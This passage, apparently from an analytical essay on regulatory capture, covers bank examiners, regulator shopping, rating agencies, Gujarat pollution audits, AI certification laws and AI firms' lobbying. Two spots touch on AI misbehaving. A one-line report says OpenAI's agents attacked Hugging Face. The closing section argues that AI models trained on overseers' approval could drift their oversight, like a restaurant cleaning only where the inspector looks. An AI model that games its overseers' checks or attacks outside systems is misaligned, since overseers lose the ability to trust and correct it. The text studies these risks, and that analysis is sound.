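The most direct evidence about identity comes from a survey of financial supervisors in the Netherlands, about half of whom had come from the industry. Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I just cannot get you out of my head*, asked them how far they agreed with statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult". Supervisors who had worked in finance longer identified with it more, but the correlation was only 0.17, so time in the industry explained about 3 per cent of the variation. Supervisors who identified more with the industry reported doing their jobs less well, but not if they also identified strongly with their own profession.

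Veltrop and de Haan present their results as evidence about capture, but their survey asked supervisors to imagine how their boss would rate them on such things as completing their duties. This doesn't measure leniency, since a former banker who regretted leaving finance might score badly and still be strict with banks. If daily contact were changing supervisors' views, one would also expect those who had done the job longer to identify more with the industry, but the survey gave no sign of this. A long career at an agency may include work on many banks, however, so a long posting at one bank could still change a supervisor's views.

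Examiners' ratings of banks are closer to the decisions that matter. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) found that observable facts about a bank explained 70 to 80 per cent of the variation in American ratings. Personal sympathy may explain some of the rest, but so do private information and lasting differences in how strict examiners are. Ratings departed further from what the observable facts predicted when examiners had more private information, perhaps because they had learned something useful about the bank or had become close to its managers.

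Banks that received unexpectedly lenient ratings later took more risks. This may be because sympathetic examiners missed the danger, but leniency can also encourage a bank to take risks it would otherwise have avoided. The method also can't detect cultural capture that has made all examiners equally lenient, because each rating would still look normal compared with the others.

Rotation gives researchers a better comparison, because a new inspector sees the same business without having dealt with its managers before. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied restaurant inspections in Florida. After allowing for differences in strictness, they found that a new inspector reported 13 to 18 per cent more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. They think this is probably because inspectors pay more attention on their first visit. Rotation may therefore improve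 inspections even if inspectors haven't become friendly with the people they inspect, so its success isn't evidence of cultural capture.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the OCC rotate the officials who manage the supervision of large banks every five years, while the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had no such requirement for its case managers, according to Starling Insights. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in 2024 that long assignments could lead to close relationships with a bank's management. It described FDIC managers who had overruled examiners without consulting them. That is a reason for concern, but managers may overrule examiners for many reasons other than friendship with the bank.

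Other research suggests that supervisors often recognise when the banks they oversee are in trouble. Correia, Luck and Verner found that American supervisors anticipated most bank failures accurately and made troubled banks admit their losses. During the global financial crisis, stricter supervision led banks to recognise more losses and pay smaller dividends, and it sped up closures, but it also reduced lending. These findings count against the idea that examiners generally adopt a bank's view of its own health. They are weaker evidence against Kwak's account, because an examiner can see that one bank is failing and still share the industry's belief that markets need few rules.

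### What cultural capture needs

Kwak's account requires a regulator who can come to like, admire or identify with the people in an industry, as users sometimes do with AI systems. Relationships need repeated contact, and group identity usually grows with it, but an official may defer to a famous economist because of their status without ever meeting them.

Agencies can't remove all of this contact without losing information and cooperation. Kwak suggests recruiting from more varied backgrounds and appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the agency's preferred policy. Veltrop and de Haan suggest training and professional groups that give supervisors a stronger identity of their own, although their survey is weak evidence that this would make them stricter.

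Cultural capture doesn't require a payment or a promise, so neither side has to trust the other to keep a secret bargain. A banker may be friendly without wanting anything in return, and an official may believe that the evidence alone persuaded them. Kwak thinks this makes the influence harder to reverse. An official who sides with an industry for money might switch sides for a better offer, but one who has adopted the industry's views may not know where those views came from.

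## Choosing one's regulator: competition among overseers

A firm that can choose its overseer may get lenient treatment without befriending, hiring or paying any official. Suppose 100 banks each pay $50,000 a year to a state banking department, which spends the money on examiners. The department downgrades ten weak banks, and four of them move to a regulator they expect to be more lenient. The department loses $200,000 a year, perhaps enough to employ two examiners. Although no bank has complained or made an offer, the department's managers have learned that downgrading banks can reduce their budget.

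In regulator shopping, the overseer a firm chooses collects the firm's fees, so the firm doesn't need to make a secret promise, as it would in a side contract. An overseer may also want large or famous firms for the prestige. An overworked agency that charges no fees has less reason to compete for firms, and may even be glad when a difficult one leaves.

Competition can also reward good overseers. A firm may switch regulators because its current one is slow or incompetent, or because it wants one whose approval people trust. Suppose a strict auditor's demands would cost a company $2 million more than a lenient auditor's. If customers know which auditor is strict and would spend enough more to add $3 million to the company's profits before that cost, the company earns more by hiring the strict one. If only half of them know the difference, the added profit falls to $1.5 million and the company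 earns more with the lenient one.

Competition should therefore favour strictness when the people who rely on a verdict can judge who issued it and take their business elsewhere, and leniency when mistakes are discovered years later or the harm falls on people who have no say in the choice of overseer. In bank supervision it seems to favour leniency, because American regulators keep their ratings of banks confidential and deposit insurance gives most customers little reason to ask about them.

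### State and federal examiners at the same bank

An American commercial bank can get its charter from the federal government or from a state. The OCC supervises federally chartered banks, while a state banking department and either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC supervise each state-chartered bank. Directly comparing these regulators' ratings is misleading, because banks choose their charters partly for the ratings they expect.

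*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by using a 1994 law under which state and federal examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks. They switch every 12 or 18 months on a schedule that doesn't depend on the bank's health, so the paper can compare the ratings that both kinds of examiner gave the same bank. Ratings run from 1, for a bank that raises no concern, to 5, for one that needs immediate attention.

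Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners upgraded banks more often, reversing some of the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in ratings of management, where examiners have the most room for judgement. Banks also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits under federal examiners. Some of these changes began shortly before the federal examiners arrived, perhaps because banks were preparing for a stricter examination. If so, the ratings understate the real difference in strictness.

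States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and fewer of their banks repaid government aid after the 2007–2009 crisis. These comparisons are less convincing than the evidence from the rotation, because state examiners were especially lenient where unemployment was high, and a weak local economy can also make banks fail.

Agarwal and colleagues found that concern for the local economy and some state agencies' lack of money and skilled staff were among the main explanations for the leniency. They found no support for corruption, in which they included the revolving door. In an earlier version, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) had named "regulatory capture by industry constituents" as a partial explanation. The later wording fits Carpenter and Moss's definition better, since officials may protect local jobs without prompting from banks.

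The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the state supervisors' professional association, objected to the study in a letter to its authors (CSBS 2012). It wrote that state and federal examiners share findings and often decide ratings together, so the study could not treat their examinations as independent. It also said that the researchers assumed the harsher rating was correct, when examiners may reasonably disagree and local officials may understand local conditions better. It complained, too, that the paper opened with the failure of Washington Mutual, a bank that no state had supervised.

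The complaint about Washington Mutual is fair, but it doesn't affect the results. Cooperation between examiners should make their ratings more alike, so it can't easily explain why they differed so much. The objection about harsher ratings is stronger. The rotation shows that federal examiners were stricter, but only the less certain evidence on bank failures suggests they were right to be.

The banks in this study didn't choose who examined them in a given year, so the rotation shows that a bank could gain from shopping for a lenient regulator but doesn't show that banks do so. However, the researchers found that banks' decisions to enter or move to a state were related to how lenient its examiners were compared with federal ones.

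Individual examiners differ too. *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) measured how far each rating departed from what the bank's observable condition predicted. The average departure was 0.12 points on the five-point scale, 20 per cent more than the gap between federal and state regulators. Some of this reflects useful judgement, since examiners' ratings predicted banks' later problems better than a simple formula did. But in the paper's simulations, a healthy bank that would otherwise have received a 2 had a 4.2 per cent chance per examination of getting a 3 or worse because of the examiner it got, and a 5 per cent chance of getting an undeserved 1. A bank with an unlucky rating might therefore gain by moving to another agency, even one that was no more lenient on average.

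### Banks that changed regulators

*The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) compares banks that switched charters with banks that didn't. Among national banks with a rating of 3, about a third of those that kept their charter got a better rating at the next examination, compared with about two thirds of those that switched to a state charter. Among state banks, the share was a third for those that kept their charter and half for those that switched to a national one.

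Those figures alone don't prove that regulators reward newcomers. Regulators are supposed to turn away unsafe applicants, so the banks that managed to switch may have been the healthier ones. Each bank may also have moved to the regulator that already thought better of it.

To rule out these explanations, Rezende used the fees that regulators charge. Fees depend on a bank's size and sometimes jump at a threshold, such as $50 million in assets in New York. A bank just above that line should be about as safe as one just below it, but it has more reason to leave for a cheaper regulator. Rezende used such differences to estimate how switching to save money affected banks' ratings. Switching raised a bank's chance of a rating of 1 or 2 to almost 100 per cent, and it helped both banks that moved to the OCC and banks that left it. If state regulators were simply more lenient, banks that moved to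 the OCC should have done worse.

Banks that had switched regulators were also more likely to fail than other banks with the same rating, which suggests that their new ratings were too generous. The fee comparison has a possible weakness, because a regulator that charges less may have less money for examiners and might miss problems without competing for anyone's business. This could explain better ratings after a move to a cheaper regulator, but not after a move to a more expensive one.

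Colonial Bank, based in Alabama, changed regulators three times between 1997 and 2008. The OCC had rated the bank a 2 in 2007 and was preparing a downgrade when Colonial moved to a state charter in 2008. The OCC believed its findings had prompted the move. Colonial failed the next year.

The best-known case is Countrywide, then the largest mortgage lender in the United States. In March 2007 it gave up its national bank charter and became a savings institution under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). Executives told the Washington Post that the OTS had presented itself as less antagonistic than Countrywide's previous regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The OTS depended on fees from the firms it supervised, and a Senate investigation later found that Washington Mutual alone had provided 12 to 15 per cent of its revenue.

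Countrywide's move is good evidence of regulator shopping but weak evidence that shopping caused the company's collapse. Countrywide had made many of its worst loans under its previous regulators, and the mortgage market was already failing when it switched. It had another reason to switch, because the OTS could supervise both the bank and its parent company. Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 and made it harder for banks to change regulators. According to *Fixing the Fracture*, a 2025 policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, political resistance blocked further mergers of bank regulators.

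### Credit ratings that the issuer pays for

A company that sells bonds usually pays a credit rating agency to judge how likely it is to repay them. Investors used to pay for the ratings instead, but Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and its rival Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this gap to compare the two systems. Between those years, Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. Once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

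More competition seems to have made credit ratings worse. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines the growth of a third agency, Fitch. As Fitch gained business, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less useful for predicting which companies would default. A high rating from an overly generous agency was still valuable to an issuer, even if investors doubted it, because many rules about what banks and pension funds could hold referred to official ratings.

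The rating agencies' worst failure was in securities built from mortgages. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported that Moody's downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Competition for fees probably contributed to these bad ratings, but the agencies also misjudged how far house prices could fall, and an agency with no competitors might have made the same mistake.

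*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) shows that shopping for ratings can distort them even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency independently has a 20 per cent chance of mistakenly approving a bad product. A seller who can ask three agencies and publish only the best answer has about a 49 per cent chance of getting a bad product approved.

| Number of overseers | Chance that a bad product passes if one approval is enough | Chance that it passes if all must approve |
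|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% |
| 3 | 49% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.03% |

Adding overseers helps the seller if any one overseer's approval is enough, and hurts the seller if all of them must approve. Requiring everyone's approval also blocks more good products. If each overseer independently has a 20 per cent chance of rejecting a good product, three of them together would block 49 per cent of good products.

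### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The clearest evidence of what happens when a regulated party can't choose its overseer comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Under a scheme that dates from 1996, many polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report them to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, and could hire a different one the following year.

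Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group continued to hire its own auditors. In the other, the researchers changed several things at once:

- a random draw assigned an auditor to each plant
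- auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool instead of from the plant
- technical staff from engineering colleges visited a random sample of the plants soon afterwards and repeated the measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched these checks

The researchers also arranged repeat measurements at plants that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which is hard to explain as honest error.

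Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the plant had not hired them. The old system's problem was therefore mainly its incentives, and the regulator could fix much of it without finding more honest auditors.

The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much emissions vary from plant to plant), with the largest cuts at the worst polluters. Better reports probably led to these cuts because the regulator could fine plants or close them, and was most likely to do so where pollution was extreme.

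The experiment can't show which change mattered most. The fixed fee was also higher than the usual price of an audit, which was often too low to cover careful work. If the regulator had only paid auditors more and still let plants choose them, it might have spent more and still received false reports. Repeat measurements, with penalties for auditors based on the results, might have worked nearly as well as the full package. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

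### Private regulators that compete to oversee AI

Several proposals would let AI companies choose their overseer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify the developers of the most advanced AI systems. Participation would be voluntary, and a participating developer that met a body's standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and how they check developers. Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. The proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom.

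Supporters of competition also argue that many overseers are harder to capture than one, but this depends on whether the company can choose among them. If it can, and it needs only one certificate, it only has to find one lenient overseer, and each newly licensed overseer makes it more likely that a lenient one exists. Several overseers give more protection if the government assigns them or requires approval from more than one.

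Having more than one overseer can also reveal leniency. Researchers discovered how lenient state bank examiners were because federal examiners had rated the same banks. That comparison wouldn't be possible if each developer hired a different overseer.

How governments pay private regulators also matters. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled an earlier proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield to make AI companies use a licensed private regulator. In the model, a regulator decides whether to invest in good tests, and companies see its choice before deciding how careful to be.

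Suppose good tests cost the regulator 1 for each company, and the government pays 3 for every unsafe company the regulator catches. If the tests are good enough to make companies behave safely, the regulator catches nobody and loses 1 per company, so it does better to invest nothing. Now suppose the government instead pays 3 per company unless it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe conduct. A regulator with good tests earns 2 per company. One without them earns 3 unless the government discovers what it missed, so it has reason to invest only if the chance of discovery is more than one in three.

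The second kind of payment worked much better in the model, but it requires a government that can recognise bad oversight. Because the model matches companies with regulators instead of letting companies choose, it shows how to stop private regulators from being lazy but not how to stop companies from seeking out the most lenient regulator.

### California's law and the bills elsewhere

California's Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) began as a plan much like Ball's. Its sponsor, Fathom, promotes private oversight of AI, and Ball was a fellow there. The first version of the bill would have protected a company from most lawsuits over injury or property damage if a private body had certified its AI system. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), Fathom told legislators that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify as certifiers.

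The committee warned in its analysis that certifiers competing for business would have reason to lower their standards. The legal protection made this risk worse, because a certificate from a lenient body would have protected a company as well as one from a strict body. The bill's author first agreed to weaken the protection to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a court could reject. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that later versions dropped the protection altogether.

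Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker law on 9 September 2026. It directs a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", but no company has to use one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit counts as evidence but doesn't settle the case. That gives developers some reason to choose a respected verifier, since a court can consider how careful the audit was. BSA, which represents software companies, still objected that the scheme was premature when California had no general requirement for AI audits.

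The law lets a developer pay its verifier at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out bonuses for good reports, but a developer can still switch verifiers after a bad one, as Gujarat's plants could with their auditors. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029 and bars those with a conflict of interest. An earlier draft would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the final ban applies only during the audit.

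Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring large developers of advanced AI to have an independent audit every year, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. The developers hire the auditors, and such a mandate creates demand for the cheapest audit that satisfies the law. But Illinois also requires developers to publish summaries of the findings, which may help outsiders notice weak audits.

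Other governments are at an earlier stage. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Connecticut's legislature passed a bill with a voluntary pilot in May 2026, which Fathom welcomed. In June, two members of Congress published a draft bill that would require large developers to hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year. The draft would also let a federal centre set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke licences.

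Evaluators can depend on a developer even when it pays them no fee. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model, which OpenAI provided for free. An evaluator that needs such help has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, though the free access doesn't show that OpenAI influenced the findings.

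A common fund would reduce that dependence, as it did in Gujarat. In June 2026 Anthropic, another leading AI developer, suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Random assignment of evaluators would be harder to copy while few organisations can do evaluations, because a developer would soon be assigned the same evaluator again.

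Repeat checks may be the most useful part of the Gujarat system to copy. California's law provides for suspending bad verifiers but doesn't require the state to repeat any of their tests. A second team could run the same tests on the same model and compare the results, much as the engineering staff in Gujarat remeasured the same chimneys. This would expose an evaluator who had reported false results, but not one whose tests were too easy.

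## AI companies and the governments that regulate them

AI companies can influence who evaluates them because they help write the laws on evaluation. In 2026 Anthropic gave congressional offices a draft bill under which developers of the most advanced AI would choose and pay their own evaluators. Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof can help show whether such efforts amount to capture.

### Accusations in opposite directions

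Critics accuse AI companies of two kinds of capture that seem to contradict each other. Some think the largest developers want expensive rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, which would be entry-barrier capture. Others think the companies want weak rules or none, which would be corrosive capture. According to *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), most people who warn of capture in AI mean the first kind. Wei and colleagues also question whether some accusers are sincere, because a company that opposes regulation gains by portraying it as a competitor's trick.

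Anthropic's conduct can seem to support either accusation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly asked the federal government to make every developer of advanced AI follow rules he proposed. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside the company. Six weeks earlier, safety advocates had attacked Anthropic for a draft bill they thought was too weak.

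Whether a rule shuts out rivals depends largely on which companies it covers. Suppose audits and reports cost a developer $5 million a year. That would be a quarter of the budget of a start-up that spends $20 million, but only 0.5 per cent of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. A law that covers every developer could drive out small companies, while one that covers only the most expensive models would deter few companies that could afford to build them. Companies have also tried to narrow such laws. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues about attempts to raise the threshold in the European Union's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced.

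A company can also want a rule that is both weak and hard on its competitors. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. They would avoid any new costs, while competitors would have to match their practices. Such a rule would be a step towards corrosive capture if legislators would otherwise have demanded more, and towards entry-barrier capture if competitors couldn't afford to comply.

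### What policy experts saw in early 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts on AI policy, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They showed each expert a table of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Kind of influence | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
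| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Academic capture, or influence through researchers | 10 |
| Information management, such as withholding facts about a model | 9 |
| Status, or officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Only one expert mentioned companies overwhelming officials with information, and nobody mentioned threats. Most did not think that companies had captured US policy on AI, although many worried about the industry's influence. Most also feared rules that were too weak, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of the three doubted that developers were trying to do this yet, because they had not turned AI into a successful business, but that reason has become much weaker since 2024.

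The interviews are good evidence that companies were using these methods, but they can't show how much any of them changed policy. The researchers found experts through lists, searches and referrals, and interviewed nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The counts may also partly reflect which methods outsiders can see, because agenda-setting happens at conferences and hearings, while an official who gave in to a threat would have reason to hide it.

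Wei and colleagues collected figures that support the experts' account of lobbying. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them. The figures do not show which lobbyists persuaded Congress.

### Counting capture in news reports

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. The mechanisms fall into five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. Two researchers read each article. They recorded 249 instances in total and found at least one in 89 of the articles. The most common argument against regulation, which appeared in 16 articles, was that it stifles innovation.

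The results depended heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. They drew 25 from a collection they had built while discussing capture, and 75 from Reuters coverage of AI regulation around three international summits and the EU's negotiations over its AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group but 3 per cent of the second. The revolving door appeared in 24 and 5 per cent, respectively. Neither group shows how often companies do these things, because lobbying often goes unreported.

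The two readers also disagreed a lot at first. They marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and no mechanisms in common in 35, so they settled the final labels by discussion. Some of the mechanisms aren't capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition. For example, a company that ignores copyright law has broken a rule without necessarily influencing anyone who makes or enforces it.

Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency, although they write that they did not measure how much of it occurs or what causes it. Their list is a useful guide to what investigators might look for, but the count of 249 is evidence of what journalists reported about AI companies, not of 249 successful attempts at capture.

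### Who brings evidence to regulators

Wagner feared that industries might overwhelm agencies with technical material, and AI companies' written comments are a natural place to look for signs of this. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used AI models to extract the sources each comment cited.

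In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Businesses cited about 17 research articles for every 100 websites, and universities cited research at about eight times that rate. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry capture regulators through information.

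This finding counts against one version of Wagner's argument, in which companies win by supplying more research than anyone else. It is weaker evidence against her main concern, the total amount of material an agency has to read, because comparing comments of equal length removes differences in that amount. A company can also support its claims with its own experience, which an agency may find harder to check than a published article. Trade associations, which often speak for businesses, cited more than twice as many government documents and three times as many legal sources as the businesses did.

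Like other studies of comments, this one leaves out private meetings. Tran and colleagues couldn't test whether comments changed policy, partly because many of the proposals had not led to a regulation.

### Former officials and campaign money

Birhane and colleagues found ten prominent cases of the revolving door in the articles they reviewed, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four, an official owned part of a company while in office. Birhane and colleagues openly criticize the industry and want to help people resist its influence, and they chose some of the articles for being about capture. The cases therefore show that such moves happen but not how common they are.

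In France, Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs, became a co-founder of the AI company Mistral. Two of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed independently mentioned his case. In office, O was known as a critic of the technology industry, but he later lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. He can't have been lenient towards Mistral as a minister, because the company didn't exist yet. His case is evidence that a company can benefit from a former official's contacts and reputation, as Emery and Faccio found with government contracts.

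Another expert recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. An extra seat at a meeting is a small advantage, and Microsoft might have got it anyway because of its size.

Companies also pay for some technical staff in congressional offices. One expert said such staff make an office less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. That could be because the staff are loyal to the industry or because they can tell which proposals wouldn't work.

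The industry has spent far more on elections. Birhane and colleagues report that Elon Musk, whose businesses include an AI developer, gave $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. Trump won and later signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have also backed a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. The PAC pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry.

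Musk backed Trump, who won, but that is weak evidence that Musk's money bought AI policy. Musk had many other interests at stake, and Trump may have opposed state rules for his own reasons. Win rates are also misleading. Suppose a fund supports 20 candidates and 17 win, 16 of whom would have won without its money. Its win rate is 85 per cent, but its money changed only one result.

Spending that fails to defeat a candidate can still influence other politicians. If a fund spends $10 million against a legislator who wins anyway, ten others may decide that AI regulation isn't worth the trouble. Dal Bó and colleagues' work on reputation explains why a group might accept such a loss. An expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described a similar reaction to an announcement alone. When Andreessen Horowitz said in 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its views and oppose those who didn't,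 many elected officials, according to the expert, took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic's representatives had quietly pitched to lawmakers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The bill would have independent evaluators check the most advanced models and report any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

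The government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. This test could exclude some serious dangers. For example, a court might decide that a 2 per cent chance of $100 billion in damage wasn't imminent, even though the expected damage would be $2 billion.

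The draft would also pre-empt, or override, some state laws. It would replace state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for advanced AI, but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. Illinois would probably lose its requirement for yearly audits. Federal agencies freed banks from state mortgage laws in a similar way.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. The FRONTIER Act would also override most state laws on advanced AI, but *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) identifies two important differences. Anthropic's draft has no licences or standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never add standards later. The draft would also stop states from suspending a model because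 of catastrophic risk. Hashim preferred some of Anthropic's other provisions, including those on companies' security.

The lack of licences and the court requirement would each make the other worse. A developer could hire a lenient evaluator, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, points out that this evaluator might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. The Commerce Department would then have to convince a court that a model was dangerous without evidence that a stricter evaluator might have found.

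Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see what the company's earlier proposals would look like as a bill. He said the damage thresholds came from California law, and that courts should guard against abuse of the power to block a model. This concern had some basis because, according to Mowshowitz, the government had already taken down one of Anthropic's models, Fable 5, without a formal procedure. Cimino also said that some members of Congress wouldn't support a bill without pre-emption of state law. He promised to rewrite that section so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

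Amodei conceded more in December. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), reports that he called the pre-emption provisions too broad and said the company shouldn't have presented the text as a complete bill. He now wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum, which would let states demand more. He also promised to support mandatory testing and audits, and powers to delay or block dangerous models. Anthropic's draft has not become law, and the company's positions on future bills will show whether it keeps these promises.

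Amodei also defended Anthropic's general approach as an attempt to get the strictest regulation that was politically possible. Whether this makes sense depends on the alternatives. Suppose the existing state laws are worth 60 to the public, Anthropic's draft 70 and the FRONTIER Act 100, and that passing the draft would end any chance of passing the FRONTIER Act. If the FRONTIER Act has a probability p of passing, waiting for it is worth

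100p + 60(1 − p),

which is more than 70 if p is above 25 per cent. People who agree about what each bill would do can therefore disagree about whether Anthropic's draft would help. Hashim would also dispute the 70, since he thinks the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

### How much of the charge critics have proved

Critics of Anthropic's draft think the public interest requires governments to be able to stop a model before it causes a catastrophe. One can test this view by asking whether stronger government powers would prevent more harm than they cause. But the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation, so a policy that fails one goal may serve another. Carpenter's practical test, which looks at what Congress intended in the laws it has passed, is little help because Congress has not yet passed a law on the safety of advanced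 AI. State laws are a better benchmark because elected legislatures have already passed them.

The second requirement, a shift in policy towards the industry's interest, is harder to meet. Anthropic's draft hasn't changed any law. Trump's order against state regulation and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are better candidates. Birhane and colleagues cite an account in which drafters weakened the code at each stage, with companies taking part, until its protections for human rights were optional. People still dispute whether these changes harmed the public.

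There is plenty of evidence that companies have acted deliberately. They have hired lobbyists and former officials, funded campaigns and, in Anthropic's case, written a bill. But Carpenter and Moss also require that such action plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift, and nobody has shown this for the American order or the European code. Governments want investment and fear falling behind other countries, so they might have relaxed their rules without much lobbying. The backlash against Anthropic's draft suggests that publicity can limit a company's influence, although the draft became public only because somebody leaked it.

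Wei and colleagues warned in 2024 that it could be premature to say that companies had captured American AI policy, and later evidence doesn't prove that they have. Corrosive capture is the better-supported concern of the two, because most documented lobbying has sought weaker or narrower rules. It would also be the harder kind to prove if it succeeded completely, because a company that persuaded Congress to do nothing would leave researchers no weakened law to compare with a stronger one.

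## Influence without a bargain: how AI systems could shape those who oversee them

An AI company can hire lobbyists and fund campaigns, as other regulated firms do. An AI system usually has nothing to pay with, but firms have also influenced their overseers without paying them. The Environmental Protection Agency relied on factories to find out what they emitted. Managers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) preferred Boeing's technical arguments to those of their own specialists. Kwak thinks that identity, status and relationships brought bank regulators round to the banks' view. Together, these cases suggest an argument from precedent:

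- Overseers can drift toward a regulated party's views or interests if they depend on it for information, if they deal with it repeatedly, or if somebody selects for whatever wins approval.
- The people and AI systems that oversee an AI model depend on it for information and deal with it repeatedly, and developers train the model on their approval.
- Oversight of AI models is therefore exposed to similar drift.

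The evidence that human overseers can be influenced is strongest for influence through information. It is weaker for repeated contact, since none of the experiments Kwak cites involved regulators making policy. Selection by approval works differently for human overseers and for AI systems. Factories in Gujarat chose their own auditors, so lenient auditors could expect more work. In AI training, the overseers' approval shapes the model. This is more like a restaurant learning where its inspector looks and cleaning only there.

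Carpenter and Moss would call such drift capture only if the model, or somebody behind it, had set out to cause it. But a check that becomes less reliable is a problem for anyone who depends on it, whatever the cause.

### Drafting federal rules with Gemini

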